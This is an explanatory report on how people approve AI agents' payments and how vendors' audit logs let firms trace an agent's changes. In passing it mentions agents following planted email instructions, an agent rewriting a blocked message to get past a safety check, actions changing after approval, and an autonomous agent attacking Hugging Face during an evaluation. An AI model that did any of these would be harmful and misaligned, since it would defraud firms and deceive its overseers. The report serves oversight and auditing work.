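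Research has paid little attention to these problems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember past work, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. The most useful precaution may be to put the irreversible step last. In the refund example, the agent could prepare the credit note as a draft and confirm the amount and the customer before making the payment. A person could then approve the payment, the only step that can't be undone.

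### What a person can approve

Approvals differ in what the person agrees to. Suppose the agent is about to pay nine suppliers:

| The person approves | What the screen might show | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | "Pay the nine invoices due on Friday" | The agent carries out the plan with a wrong amount or account |
| Each action | "Allow the agent to create a payment?", nine times | The person stops reading, or has too little information to judge |
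| The exact payment | "$4,200 to Denton Printing, account ending 4471" | The details are accurate, but the firm does not owe the money |

Approving an agent's whole plan is the least tiring option, and it lets the person see how the steps fit together. Approving each action separately can hide a dangerous combination. Requests to add Denton Printing as a supplier on Monday, approve its invoice on Wednesday and pay it on Friday would each look ordinary. The person would see the pattern in the plan if the agent had a complete one at the start.

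Action-by-action approval depends heavily on what the screen shows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some products ask only "Allow this action?", so the user has to guess what the action will do. In tl;dv's test, HubSpot's connector gave more detail, showing the record, the field, the current value and the new value before waiting for an answer. But Claude also offered to let the user skip these confirmations for the rest of the session.

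Surapani and colleagues would also show the person where the request came from, including any outside content that influenced it, and let them edit or narrow the action as well as accept or refuse it. For Denton Printing, the most useful detail to show might be that the agent had added the supplier four days earlier.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, supports two of these approaches. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present approves the exact purchase, while a user who will be absent approves limits and the agent fills in the details later. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the possible limits, including a price range, a set of permitted sellers, a total budget and a number of repeat purchases. In both cases the approval screen must run on ordinary software without a language model, so the agent cannot control what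 the user sees.

Kaushik, chief technology officer of the login standards body FIDO Alliance, wrote in May 2026 that payment systems assume a human is present at checkout and provide little evidence of what the user intended. AP2 addresses that gap, but it is designed for shopping. Its payment approval identifies the seller by an ID, a name and optionally a website. It has no field for the seller's bank account, so it would not be enough for a firm worried about altered account numbers.

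### A payment that changes after approval

An agent can change where a payment goes after the owner has approved it. Suppose the owner approves $4,200 to Denton Printing at noon, and the payment application looks up the supplier's account number when it sends the money at five. If the agent updates Denton's bank details at three because of an email it has just read, the money goes to the new account. The owner approved only the name and the amount, and the account number came from a record that could still change.

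Binding the approval to the exact payment prevents this. It could work as follows:

1. The agent sends the full payment details, including the account number, to a program that it cannot alter.
2. The program displays those details to the owner in its own words, without relying on the agent's description.
3. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the details change: *h = H(amount, currency, payee, account, expiry)*.
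4. The owner approves that fingerprint, for one use only.
5. Just before sending the money, the program computes the fingerprint again from the details it is about to use, and refuses if the two differ.

The change at three o'clock would alter the account and therefore the fingerprint, so the owner would have to approve again. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found that an agent's action could change after approval on four of the eight agent platforms where they could measure this, and that binding the approval to the exact action prevented it.

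European payment law has used this idea for years. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the code that confirms an online payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either one invalidates the code. For a batch of payments, the code must match the total and the specified payees. The European Banking Authority has clarified that the code must link to every payee in the batch and that the payer should be able to check the list.

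The batch rule is relevant to the wrong bank details in payroll. A wrong account number does not change the total of a pay run, so an owner who approves only "$31,500 for ten employees" cannot notice it. A list of names would not reveal it either, because the names are still correct. The owner therefore has to see and approve the account number too. PYMNTS reports that finance chiefs are moving towards approvals of this kind, kept outside the agent and tied to the amount, recipient and account.

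Binding ensures only that the firm pays what the person approved. If Denton Printing is a fake company and the person approves a payment to it, binding won't stop the payment.

### How carefully people check

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the figure alone does not prove that users are careless.

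Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

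Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the alternative. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where a wrong answer had no consequences for them. The comparison leaves out how often auto mode blocks harmless commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

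*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studied 16 people who use AI agents. Only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that inadequate human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not explained what the command would do. Some cases involved both.

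People who use automatic approval heavily may still be paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have switched from checking every step to watching the work as a whole. Such monitoring would not be enough for a payment, which can go through before anyone interrupts.

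All these studies concern software development or general use of agents, and none measured how people approve payments. A bookkeeper may find a supplier's name and an amount much easier to judge than a line of code. But someone who approves payments to the same 20 suppliers every week has even more reason to stop reading the requests.

### The case for approvals

This evidence is a good reason to stop asking people to approve everything, but a weaker reason to stop asking them about a few important things. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections were probably about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people engage when they understand what they are approving and care about the answer.

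Permission prompts with better options also help. *Options, Not Clicks* tested an interface that offered limited permissions, such as allowing email only to addresses at one company. People using this interface granted limited permissions 46.3% of the time, 3.5 times as often as people with ordinary prompts.

Even a poor reviewer can catch an error that repeats. If the owner notices each wrong payment with a probability of 13.6%, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one of ten is

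*1 − 0.864^10 ≈ 0.77*

By then, several payments may have gone out, and a single large fraud would probably succeed. So the calculation supports using approval alongside spending limits and an automatic hold on new accounts.

The reviewer may also know things that no automated check can find, such as that Denton Printing closed last year. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. But in October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A small firm on one of those plans should check its settings, because the agent may not ask before every change.

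Surapani and colleagues suggest matching the control to the risk. An agent could read ordinary records freely, while the application checks moderately risky changes and a person approves payments, deletions and permission changes. Dean Quiambao, an accountant quoted by The Daily Upside, says the people who configure an agent should not also approve its accounting results. In the ten-person firm, the office manager could run the agent and the owner could release payments from a login the agent cannot use, which would restore a basic segregation of duties.

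Larger companies already use a version of this arrangement. PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* reports that an agent from Coupa, which sells software for managing company spending, prepared 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks. A person or a separate system still had to release them. The payments came in 14 batches of about 171 each. Few people would read 171 lines with equal care, so the approver needs to see new suppliers, changed accounts and unusual amounts first.

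## What each application's log says about an agent's change

The office manager looking into the two wrong changes starts with whatever the payroll and customer records applications logged about them. How much they logged depends on the vendor. The table compares seven records from five vendors. A dash means the documents discussed below do not cover that point.

| Record | Who appears to have made the change | Name of the agent or connector | Old and new values | Kept for | Access |
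|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuickBooks Online audit log | "System Administration", or the user who connected the app (accounts differ) | No | Detailed history for some transactions only | Two years | Administrators, on the Simple Start, Essentials, Plus and Advanced plans |
| HubSpot audit log | The user | Yes, the Claude connector | — | — | The connector works on every HubSpot plan |
| HubSpot property history | A source, such as "Integration" | HubSpot's own agents, but probably not outside ones | Yes | — | — |
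| NetSuite system notes | The user, with the role used | No | Yes | — | Users see their own changes, administrators see all |
| NetSuite log of agent calls | The user's email address | Yes, through the integration it belongs to | No | 21 days | Administrators and users with permission, at no extra charge |
| Microsoft Entra audit log | A program or a user | Yes, in an added field | — | — | Some agent features need an extra licence |
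| Gusto log of tool calls | — | The tool's name | The values sent | — | Gusto keeps it |

### QuickBooks and its system account

Nobody can switch off the QuickBooks audit log. It covers sign-ins, settings, transactions, payroll submissions and edits to employee records, so it also serves as a payroll log for firms that pay staff through QuickBooks. According to Intuit's *Use the audit log in QuickBooks Online*, when a third-party app sends data to QuickBooks or changes existing data, the event appears under "System Administration", one of a few user profiles that QuickBooks creates to label certain events.

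QuickBooks also uses the "System Administration" label for many other events, including when it adds a recurring expense, when a bank feed updates, and when an edit to one record changes another. If the agent deletes an invoice on a Saturday night, the owner can find the deletion because the log keeps an entry for deleted transactions. But to find everything the agent did that weekend, the owner would have to filter for that label, which also returns whatever QuickBooks did by itself, 150 entries at a time.

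The QuickBooks audit log lists an integration's edits under the user who set up the connection, according to *QuickBooks Online Audit Log* by Client Hub, whose software updates transactions in its customers' QuickBooks accounts. Client Hub therefore advises customers to create a separate QuickBooks user called "Client Hub", with its own email address, and to connect through that user so that the integration's changes stand out.

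The two accounts contradict each other. Insightful Accountant's *I see changes by System Administration in my QBO Audit Log* supports Intuit, and Intuit should know how its own log works. But Client Hub's customers would presumably complain if the separate user never appeared in their logs. The label may depend on how an app connects or what it changes, though neither company mentions this. Under both accounts, the agent is a hidden operator, because its changes either look like those of QuickBooks' background processes or carry the name of the person who connected it.

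Neither Intuit's announcement of its new invoice tools nor its help page for the Claude connector mentions the audit log, although Intuit promises in the announcement that every action remains "reviewable and human-verified". A firm can find out how the log records an agent's change by asking the agent to add a made-up customer and then looking for the entry.

If the entry appears under the connecting user, Client Hub's advice to use a separate user would also work for an AI agent. However, that user would usually need administrator rights to connect an app, so the firm would have to create another powerful account to get a clearer log.

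What the log shows also depends on who is viewing it. Intuit's *How clients and accountants view the audit log* gives the example of Craig, a landscaper who has given two accounting firms access to the company's books. When an employee of one firm makes a change, Craig can see which firm made it. Craig would probably have to ask the firm whether it used an agent.

### HubSpot's two histories

When HubSpot's Claude connector gained write access, HubSpot announced that its audit log would attribute each creation or update made through it to both the user and the connector. Someone who checks the log can therefore tell a salesperson's own edits from those made through Claude.

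Most staff will look first at the record itself. HubSpot keeps a property history for each field, which shows each change and its source. HubSpot's list of sources, updated in August 2026, has about 50 labels. A manual edit shows the user's name and email address. An agent built with HubSpot's agent builder, which is in beta, appears by name with a link and the name of its creator. HubSpot's customer service agent also appears by name, and changes made by AI features in HubSpot's tools are labelled "HubSpot AI".

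The list has no label for an outside agent such as Claude, so Claude's changes presumably come under "Integration", which covers any connected app. That would explain what the office manager found beside the credit limit, and the audit log might give a fuller answer. In the property history, HubSpot gives its own agents better labels than it gives other companies' agents.

### NetSuite's split record

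NetSuite keeps unusually good evidence about a change and separate evidence about an agent's call, but the customer has to connect them.

NetSuite records changes in system notes. According to Oracle's *System Notes Overview*, each note contains the date and time, the person, the interface, the type of change, the field, and its old and new values. No user, script or app can edit a note. If the ten-person firm used NetSuite, the notes would show what the customer's credit limit had been before the weekend and whose login was used to change it.

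The notes are less informative about how the change was made. They record this as a "context", and Oracle's *Available Context Values* includes spreadsheet imports, the mobile interface, the web store and nine kinds of script, but has no value for AI or MCP. Oracle's *Execution Context Types*, a longer list for programmers, has no such entry either.

In a 2025 forum thread, *For all of you working with this new Connector*, a NetSuite user reported that after they updated a customer record from Claude, the system notes gave the context as "Restlet". A RESTlet is a script that outside programs can call over the web. Another person in the thread had built an MCP server on RESTlets before Oracle released its connector. Conventional integrations also use RESTlets, so the label doesn't show whether an AI agent or a fixed-rule program made a change.

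Oracle's *Connect to the NetSuite AI Connector Service* explains that every outside program has an integration record in NetSuite, with an execution log tab that lists the calls it made. Claude gets its own integration record the first time someone connects it, so the log identifies the AI product. Since March 2026, each new ChatGPT connection has needed a separate integration record because of a change in how ChatGPT logs in. This makes setup more tedious but keeps each connection's calls apart.

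For each call, the log records the time, duration, status, user's email address, method and URL path. It doesn't record which business record changed or the values. The path may not show which tool the agent used, because Oracle's *NetSuite AI Connector Service FAQ* tells AI products to send their calls to a single address ending in `/all`, and MCP puts the tool's name inside the message.

The bigger problem is that NetSuite keeps these entries for only 21 days. Suppose a firm reviews its credit limits every quarter and wrong changes are spread evenly over the 91 days. The share of them that would still have an entry in the execution log at the review is

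*21 / 91 ≈ 0.23*

For the other 77%, the firm would have only the system note, with an employee's name and a label such as "RESTlet".

Oracle's claim that NetSuite's logs provide traceability is fair for the first three weeks, provided somebody matches the two records by user and time, but it is harder to defend after that. Oracle's *Associated Risks, Controls, and Mitigation Strategies* states that NetSuite logs all use of MCP tools, "providing traceability and accountability", and Oracle promises "full traceability" in NetSuite's setup guide.

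NetSuite users have found a partial remedy. In another thread, *Hey all, is there a log or saved search possible*, someone points out that system notes record the role a user was logged in with. If staff use one role only for AI work, an administrator can search for changes made in that role. This fails if people also use the role for their own work. NetSuite already advises separate roles for agents, and its connector does not work with the Administrator role. An administrator could also give the agent's role an obvious name, such as "AI agent, receivables", at no extra cost.

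In the notes, a user with basic permission can see only the changes made under their own name, which would include those their agent made. Only an administrator or someone with a special permission can see what a colleague's agent did.

Before AI agents arrived, NetSuite was already recording software's changes under people's names. In *System Notes for Upgrades*, a customer complains that when Oracle upgrades NetSuite, the changes appear in the system notes under the customer's own account.

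### Microsoft Entra's added field

Entra's logs cover logins and changes to the company directory, so they can show that an agent logged in or created a user account, but not that it raised a credit limit. Many companies would start with these logs to find out which agents they have and what access those agents received.

Microsoft states in its FAQ that audit logs do not distinguish agent identities by default. An agent acting under its own identity appears as a service principal, Entra's term for a program's account. An agent with a user account appears as a user, as a person would.

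According to Microsoft's guide to these logs, audit events now carry a field called `agentType`, and any value other than `notAgentic` means an agent was involved. Another field, `blueprintId`, identifies the template the agent came from. The sign-in logs have a filter called "Is Agent". The event names have not changed, so an administrator who reads only those will still see the creation of an agent as "Add service principal".

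Software that reads the logs has to change too. A program that fetches them through Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's online services, gets the value for an agent's user account, the one people are most likely to mistake for an employee's, only if its request includes a particular header. Microsoft warns that monitoring built around the older identity types "will miss agent traffic entirely". A separate log of requests made through Graph still mixes agents with other identities, so an administrator has to compare it with the sign-in logs to tell them apart.

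Other Microsoft records also have gaps. Asböck (2026), in *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*, tested how Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, recorded an administrator's decisions about agents. Purview recorded the blocking of some agents and the change that disabled third-party ones, but it recorded nothing about Microsoft's ready-made agents or those in SharePoint, the company's document-sharing product, even after the administrator had blocked them.

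Some of the better tools also cost extra. Microsoft offers Purview's features for observing agents only with its Microsoft 365 E7 or Agent 365 subscriptions (Microsoft, 2026). *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, reports that Entra's licensing for agents now also requires Agent 365, which some existing customers can buy as an add-on. A small firm that pays for neither subscription may have agents in its directory but only basic records of what they did there.

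### Gusto's log of tool calls

Gusto's log of tool calls is more specific than most of these records because it keeps the values sent. If an agent used `update_payroll` to enter 80 hours for someone who worked 8, the log should show that the 80 came from a tool call and not from someone typing in Gusto.

A log of calls to Gusto's official server would not necessarily help with the wrong bank details. An agent could not have changed them through that server, and the log probably wouldn't contain a change made through Composio's toolkit or the office manager's browser, so an empty log would not rule out the agent.

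### What the agent vendor keeps

The agent vendor can hold evidence that none of these applications has, including the user's request and the agent's tool calls in every application during the task. Until recently, even large customers could not get this evidence for Claude Cowork through Anthropic's main channel for providing it.

That channel is the Compliance API, which lets a company's security staff retrieve records of how employees use Claude. It already covered ordinary Claude chats, and in August 2026, seven months after launching Cowork, Anthropic added Cowork sessions in beta for Enterprise customers. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, a session record now contains the prompts and responses, the content of tool calls (including those made through MCP), the user's verified ID and email address, and timestamps. The beta still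 leaves out some Claude Code sessions, such as those on the web and on other companies' cloud services.

If the ten-person firm had such a record for its weekend tasks, the office manager could look for a call that sent the new account number and read what came before it. That might be an email from the employee, a planted instruction or nothing relevant.

According to an Anthropic training course, Claude captures transcripts of sessions on employees' own computers only while the Compliance API is on, and nobody can fill in the gaps later. The course does not list sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud, including scheduled tasks there, among the records that depend on the API being on. A firm that turned the API on after an incident might therefore still find a record of a task that ran in the cloud, but not of one that ran on an employee's laptop.

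Anthropic keeps transcripts from employees' computers for six years unless the customer chooses a shorter period, which can be as little as 30 days. A company that chooses 30 days for good privacy reasons might later find a suspicious, months-old change in its QuickBooks log and no longer have the transcript. Companies can copy the transcripts they need to their own archive before the period ends.

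### What a small firm can see

According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*, the Compliance API is available only to Enterprise customers and users of the Claude Platform, Anthropic's service for developers. For the Claude Platform, the API doesn't include prompts or responses. HubSpot's connector, which lets Claude change HubSpot records, works with the Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans. Of these, only Enterprise includes access to the Compliance API.

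A small firm can still read the conversation in the Claude app, unless the person who ran the task has deleted it. The conversation can be very informative because it includes the request and Claude's report of its work. But it is a poor audit log because the person under investigation may control it, and an owner who wants to know what every employee's agent did last month would have to ask each employee.

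Another possible source is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending operational data from software to a monitoring system. In current versions of Claude's desktop app, Cowork's export contains only metadata by default, according to Anthropic's course. It omits prompts, responses and tool inputs unless an administrator sets the `otlpContentCapture` device policy. Some older versions sent this content unless the policy prevented it, so two computers in one office could be exporting different amounts of data.

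A firm also needs a system to receive and store the data, which a business with ten staff is unlikely to have. With the default settings, the export could help establish that Cowork was running under the office manager's account on Saturday evening. It would not contain the bank account number Claude sent, because those settings exclude tool inputs. Anthropic treats telemetry as optional and advises companies to rely on the Compliance API for content, which is little help to a firm that would have to move to Enterprise to buy it.

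### What better design could fix

Many of these gaps come from choices that vendors could reverse. HubSpot names the Claude connector in its audit log, and Microsoft added a field that marks agents, so vendors can identify agents in their logs without waiting for a new standard. QuickBooks could show the name of the app that made a change instead of "System Administration", since customers have to authorise each app separately. NetSuite could add an "AI connector" context to its system notes.

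commercetools (2026), which sells software for running online shops, shows how small such a change can be. In July 2026 it began sending customers a log entry for each tool an agent runs through its MCP server. The entry includes the tool's name, the outcome, the duration and an identifier for the session. With the session identifier, a customer can group the calls that belong together, which NetSuite's published list of fields does not offer. But the new fields include neither the user nor the values the agent sent, so this log would be better for finding a failed call than for explaining a successful one.

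Vendors also make business decisions about how long to keep a log and which plans include it. QuickBooks keeps its audit log for two years, and NetSuite could keep records of its connector's calls for longer than 21 days. Anthropic could offer session records to Team customers. Longer retention carries a privacy risk, because full transcripts may contain salaries and customers' personal data. Keeping a short entry with the user, tool, record and values for two years would avoid most of that risk.

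Better labels in the log would still depend on how the agent reached the application. When a customer authorises a connector, the application gives it an identity, which is better evidence than the name a program may give itself in an MCP message. An agent that works in the user's browser provides neither, so redesigning the log would not help in that case.

### What a correct name would not settle

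Anthropic's Claude Tag, in public beta, goes further than most products in naming the agent. It lets a company's staff give Claude work in the channels of Slack, a workplace chat application. Instead of using an employee's login, Claude works through service accounts that the company creates for it, and its actions in each connected application appear under those accounts, according to Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done*.

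An administrator can list everything Claude Tag changed in the customer records, but Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no per-action log of every task and who asked". When Claude Tag changes code, it links the change to the Slack conversation that led to it. For other applications, the only trace Anthropic describes is the service account's name. If five salespeople ask Claude Tag to update customer records on the same afternoon, the log shows that Claude raised a credit limit, but someone has to search Slack to find out which of the five asked for it. For scheduled work, the company can see who created the schedule, but that person may never have seen the particular change.

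HubSpot's log records the user as well as the connector, but the user's name shows only that the agent had that person's authority. The entry could be the same whether a salesperson compared the old and new values before approving the change or had told Claude to stop asking for confirmation. To distinguish these cases, the log would need to record the approval and what the person saw on the screen.

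A correct name in the log also doesn't show whether the agent misread an email or followed a planted instruction. If a thief used the connector's token, the log could wrongly name the agent, and a firm that trusted it would investigate the agent instead of the theft.

An application can record only its own part of a task. When the agent copied a salary into a customer note, the customer records application would log a new note by a named agent. Some products also log reading. Sage Intacct's *Audit Trail*, which covers an accounting application, includes an event for viewing a record. If the payroll application also logged views, it would show that the agent had opened the account manager's pay. Both entries would be accurate and look harmless, but neither would show that the number in the note came from payroll.

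## Tracing one change through several vendors' logs

Tracing a change from one end of a task to the other means joining entries from several companies' logs. Attribution means establishing which person, agent and tool caused a recorded change, and it depends on a chain:

*person → agent → tool → application → changed field*

Some record has to support each link, and each link can break in its own way.

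| Link | What a record has to show | How the link breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Person to agent | Who gave the agent the task or set up its schedule | Several staff share one agent, or someone deletes the conversation |
| Agent to tool | Which call the agent made, and with what values | The agent vendor keeps no transcript, or the firm cannot get it |
| Tool to application | Which request reached the application as a result | A server in between uses its own credential, so the request arrives under another name |
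| Application to changed field | Which field the request altered, with its old and new values | The application logs requests and changes separately |

A log can correctly name the agent that made a call and still omit the earlier steps that led to it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that passes a task to a second agent, which uses a third party's skill to call an outside service. The log shows the second agent's call, but not that the first agent started the task or that the second agent picked the skill while it was working.

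### The wrong bank details, traced twice

Suppose the payroll entry for the wrong account number shows the office manager's name and the time 21:14 on Saturday. The payroll vendor's log shows no calls to its official server that evening. However, the firm had also connected a third-party toolkit that can change bank details, and the firm cannot see that toolkit's log. In its summary of the weekend's work, the agent said only that it had filled in some missing details.

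The agent was therefore working on payroll that evening and had a way to make the change. But someone with the office manager's password or a stolen token could also have made it. The office manager corrects the number and never finds out what happened.

Now suppose the payroll entry also names the agent and contains a request identifier. The toolkit's log has the same identifier beside a call that added a bank account, and it records the account number the agent sent. The agent vendor's transcript also contains the identifier, and shows that the agent had just read an email thread in which the employee gave a new account number. An older number for expense claims appeared further down the thread, and the agent copied that one. The schedule names the office manager as the person who set up the task.

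The firm now knows that the agent made a copying mistake and that every other detail the agent took from an email that night needs checking. Tracing the change required three vendors to store the same identifier and the firm to have access to all three logs.

### Matching entries by time

Without a shared identifier, an investigator usually has to match entries by time and account name. This works for an account that makes two changes a day but not for a busy one.

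Suppose the customer records application logs every integration's changes under one generic account, which makes 40 changes an hour. The office manager knows roughly when the agent raised the credit limit, but differences between the vendors' clocks mean that the logs can be matched only within a one-minute window. If the other changes arrive at random, the average number in that window is 40/60, or about 0.67, and the chance of at least one other candidate is

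*1 − e^(−40/60) ≈ 0.49*

An investigator who picked a candidate at random would be right about 73% of the time. If the task passed through three such accounts, the chance of finding exactly one candidate at each would be only about 14%. Narrowing the window to ten seconds would cut the chance of finding more than one candidate to about 11%, but two vendors' clocks may differ by more than ten seconds.

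Agents make changes in bursts. One that tidies customer records might make 40 changes in two minutes and then stop, so almost any of those changes would have several others close to it in time. The changed values can help match entries if both logs keep them, because an unusual credit limit is easier to match than a field that changed from "open" to "closed".

A correlation identifier removes the ambiguity. The agent's software creates a long random value when the task starts and sends it with every call, and each application stores it with the change. The investigator can then search for that value to find the task's changes, even if the account made many others. A second identifier, unique to each call, is also useful for finding the one call that raised the credit limit among the dozens a task may involve.

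The identifier links entries but does not prove who wrote them, because any program that obtains it could attach it to its own requests.

### One email in three Microsoft logs

Graeber used such an identifier to reconstruct how an agent sent the test email with the subject "Here is your invoice". The reconstruction went as follows:

1. The mail system's log showed that an agent sent the message on Graeber's behalf at 15:27:05 UTC on 8 May 2026. The entry included the recipient and an internet address, but that address belonged to Microsoft, so it was doubtful evidence of where the request had come from.
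2. Graeber took two values from this entry, one identifying the access token and one identifying the request, and looked for them in the log of calls to Microsoft Graph. An entry there matched both. It confirmed that the agent had used Graph to send the email and gave the true internet address.
3. Graeber then looked for the token identifier in the sign-in logs. The matching entry gave the agent's name, Agent001, and listed the permissions in the token. The sign-in had taken place 20 seconds before the email.

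The mail log stores the token identifier in `UniqueTokenId`, the Graph log in `SignInActivityId` and the sign-in log in `UniqueTokenIdentifier`. The Graph log also has a `UniqueTokenId` field, but in this case it was empty, so an investigator who searched only that field would have found nothing in that log.

Matching by time could also have failed, because the mail and Graph logs both record the token as issued at 15:21:45, five minutes before the time in the sign-in log.

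Even with all three entries, Graeber had to infer that the agent was acting for a user, because Microsoft does not label this kind of sign-in explicitly. The sign-in entry marked the program as an agent and the account it acted for as "notAgentic". Graeber had learned what that combination meant by reproducing each kind of agent sign-in and comparing the logs.

The reconstruction was possible because the agent used one token throughout and all three logs recorded its identifier. Microsoft issued the token and ran every system involved. The logs still do not record the agent's task, so the trace leads to the user whose authority the agent had but not to that user's request.

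### When the next system belongs to another vendor

If Agent001 had changed a payroll record at another company, the trace would probably have stopped at Microsoft's last log. The payroll vendor would have issued its own token with its own identifier, and Microsoft's identifier would not have appeared in the payroll log. The investigator would have had to match the records by time, the user's email address and the values changed. Gusto's log of tool calls keeps a request number, but this would help only if the agent vendor had stored the same number.

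Someone also has to obtain the records from vendors with different retention periods and access rules. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how several parties, each with part of a trace, could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding the complete record.

Even experts can struggle to trace an agent's actions across companies. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained an attack by an autonomous agent in 2026. OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in an evaluation it was running. The attacker was found to be OpenAI's agent only when the two investigations connected. The attack traffic had given Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene.

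Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace a stranger's agent to its owner. An authorised investigator places a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent will read, such as an invented reference code in a support message. The investigator notes the time and asks the model's vendor to search its logs for the canary within a narrow window around that time. A match identifies the session and the customer account behind it.

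In tests, the search found every reference code inserted into a conversation. But a malicious owner could rewrite all incoming text before it reaches the model, which would destroy the code. The tests therefore also covered canaries made from properties of the text, such as a particular writing style. When each marked conversation had five of these properties and any three counted as a match, the search found 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked ones. When the owner knew the full list of possible properties and rewrote each one it found, the success rate fell to 19.2%. The method also depends on a vendor that hosts the model, so it cannot trace an agent whose owner runs the model privately.

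The ten-person firm already knows who owns its agent, but a similar search might still help. Chocron and colleagues accept as a canary any sufficiently long string that is unique within the search window, and the wrong account number would probably qualify. If the agent vendor found that number in a session from Saturday evening, the office manager could look at what the agent had been reading. If the search found nothing, that would point to theft instead. The vendor would have to agree to the search and still have the logs.

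### How many organisations can trace an agent

Tracing is difficult even within one organisation. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that only 28% of respondents could reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system across all environments. Another 46% could do so in some environments, 9% could not at all and 16% were unsure.

Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 285 IT and security professionals online in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing the identities of people and agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

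Strata describes the 28% as able to trace actions to a "human sponsor", but the Alliance's wording was "a human or system". The 28% may therefore include respondents who could trace an action only to another program, so the share that can find a responsible person may be lower. Buying tracing software does not seem to be enough, since 45% said they had end-to-end session tracing. Shared accounts, which 35% relied on to authenticate agents, may be part of the reason.

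The sponsor benefits from a worrying result, and the survey is more than a year old, but other evidence supports its finding. Delinea's survey found a similarly low share for sensitive access. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% cannot clearly tell agents' activity from people's. That survey was commissioned by Aembit, another identity vendor. Surapani and colleagues, who had no such sponsor, found few documented deployments in which a person could reliably trace an agent's actions, limit them and contest them afterwards.

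### What an audit has to establish

Nian and colleagues break the problem into five dimensions. They argue that an audit needs all five to reach a defensible verdict.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | What the firm would need for the bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The tool call, its values and its result |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Failed attempts, retries, approvals and handoffs |
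| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | Every field that the firm's rule refers to |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from the person to the tool |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Protection against later changes |

A log can record an agent's final action accurately but omit the steps that led to it. Suppose an agent tries to send an email, a safety check blocks it, the agent rewrites the message and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent sent an ordinary message or found a way round the check.

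The result on policy checkability is the most useful for anyone designing a log. When an auditor checks a rule against a log, there are three possible outcomes: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the log cannot settle it. Let *F* be the set of fields needed to check a rule *π*, and let *L* be the log. Then

*if some field in F is missing from every relevant entry, π(L) = ⊥*

where ⊥ means "undecidable". Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result, but it has a large practical consequence. Suppose the firm requires the owner to approve every new bank account. If the payroll log has no field for approvals, it could contain 10,000 perfect entries and still not show whether anyone broke the rule. One extra field would be worth more than years of additional entries.

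But a blank in that field could mean either that nobody approved the change or that the system failed to record the approval, so the log should record a refusal or a missing approval explicitly. The result also applies only to rules that software can check mechanically. A rule such as "do not reveal anything that could identify a customer" requires judgement even when the log is complete.

### Testing the cost, and working without logs

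Such detailed records could slow agents down, an objection that Nian and colleagues tested with Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. Before each call runs, Aegis extracts the text from the call's values, scans it for signs of risk and applies the customer's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and signs a record of the decision.

Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds across 1,000 consecutive calls, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so few users would notice the added delay. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a selected set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

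The results for attribution were weaker. Aegis recorded which agent made a call and in which session, but not the whole chain of requests behind it. It could show that the agent had sent the wrong account number, but not which person or other agent had started the task.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a method that can help when logs are missing. It slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so an auditor who has the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In teams of four to six agents, the method assigned about 82% to 87% of tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces, to the right agent. In a harder test that removed all the agents' identifiers, its agent-level score was only 22% to 24%, though the methods it was compared with scored about 4% or less.

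This would not have helped with the bank details, because the method needs text that the model could have worded differently, and an account number has to be copied from the email exactly. The method might help show which agent wrote a long note on a customer's record, if someone had set up the keys beforehand.

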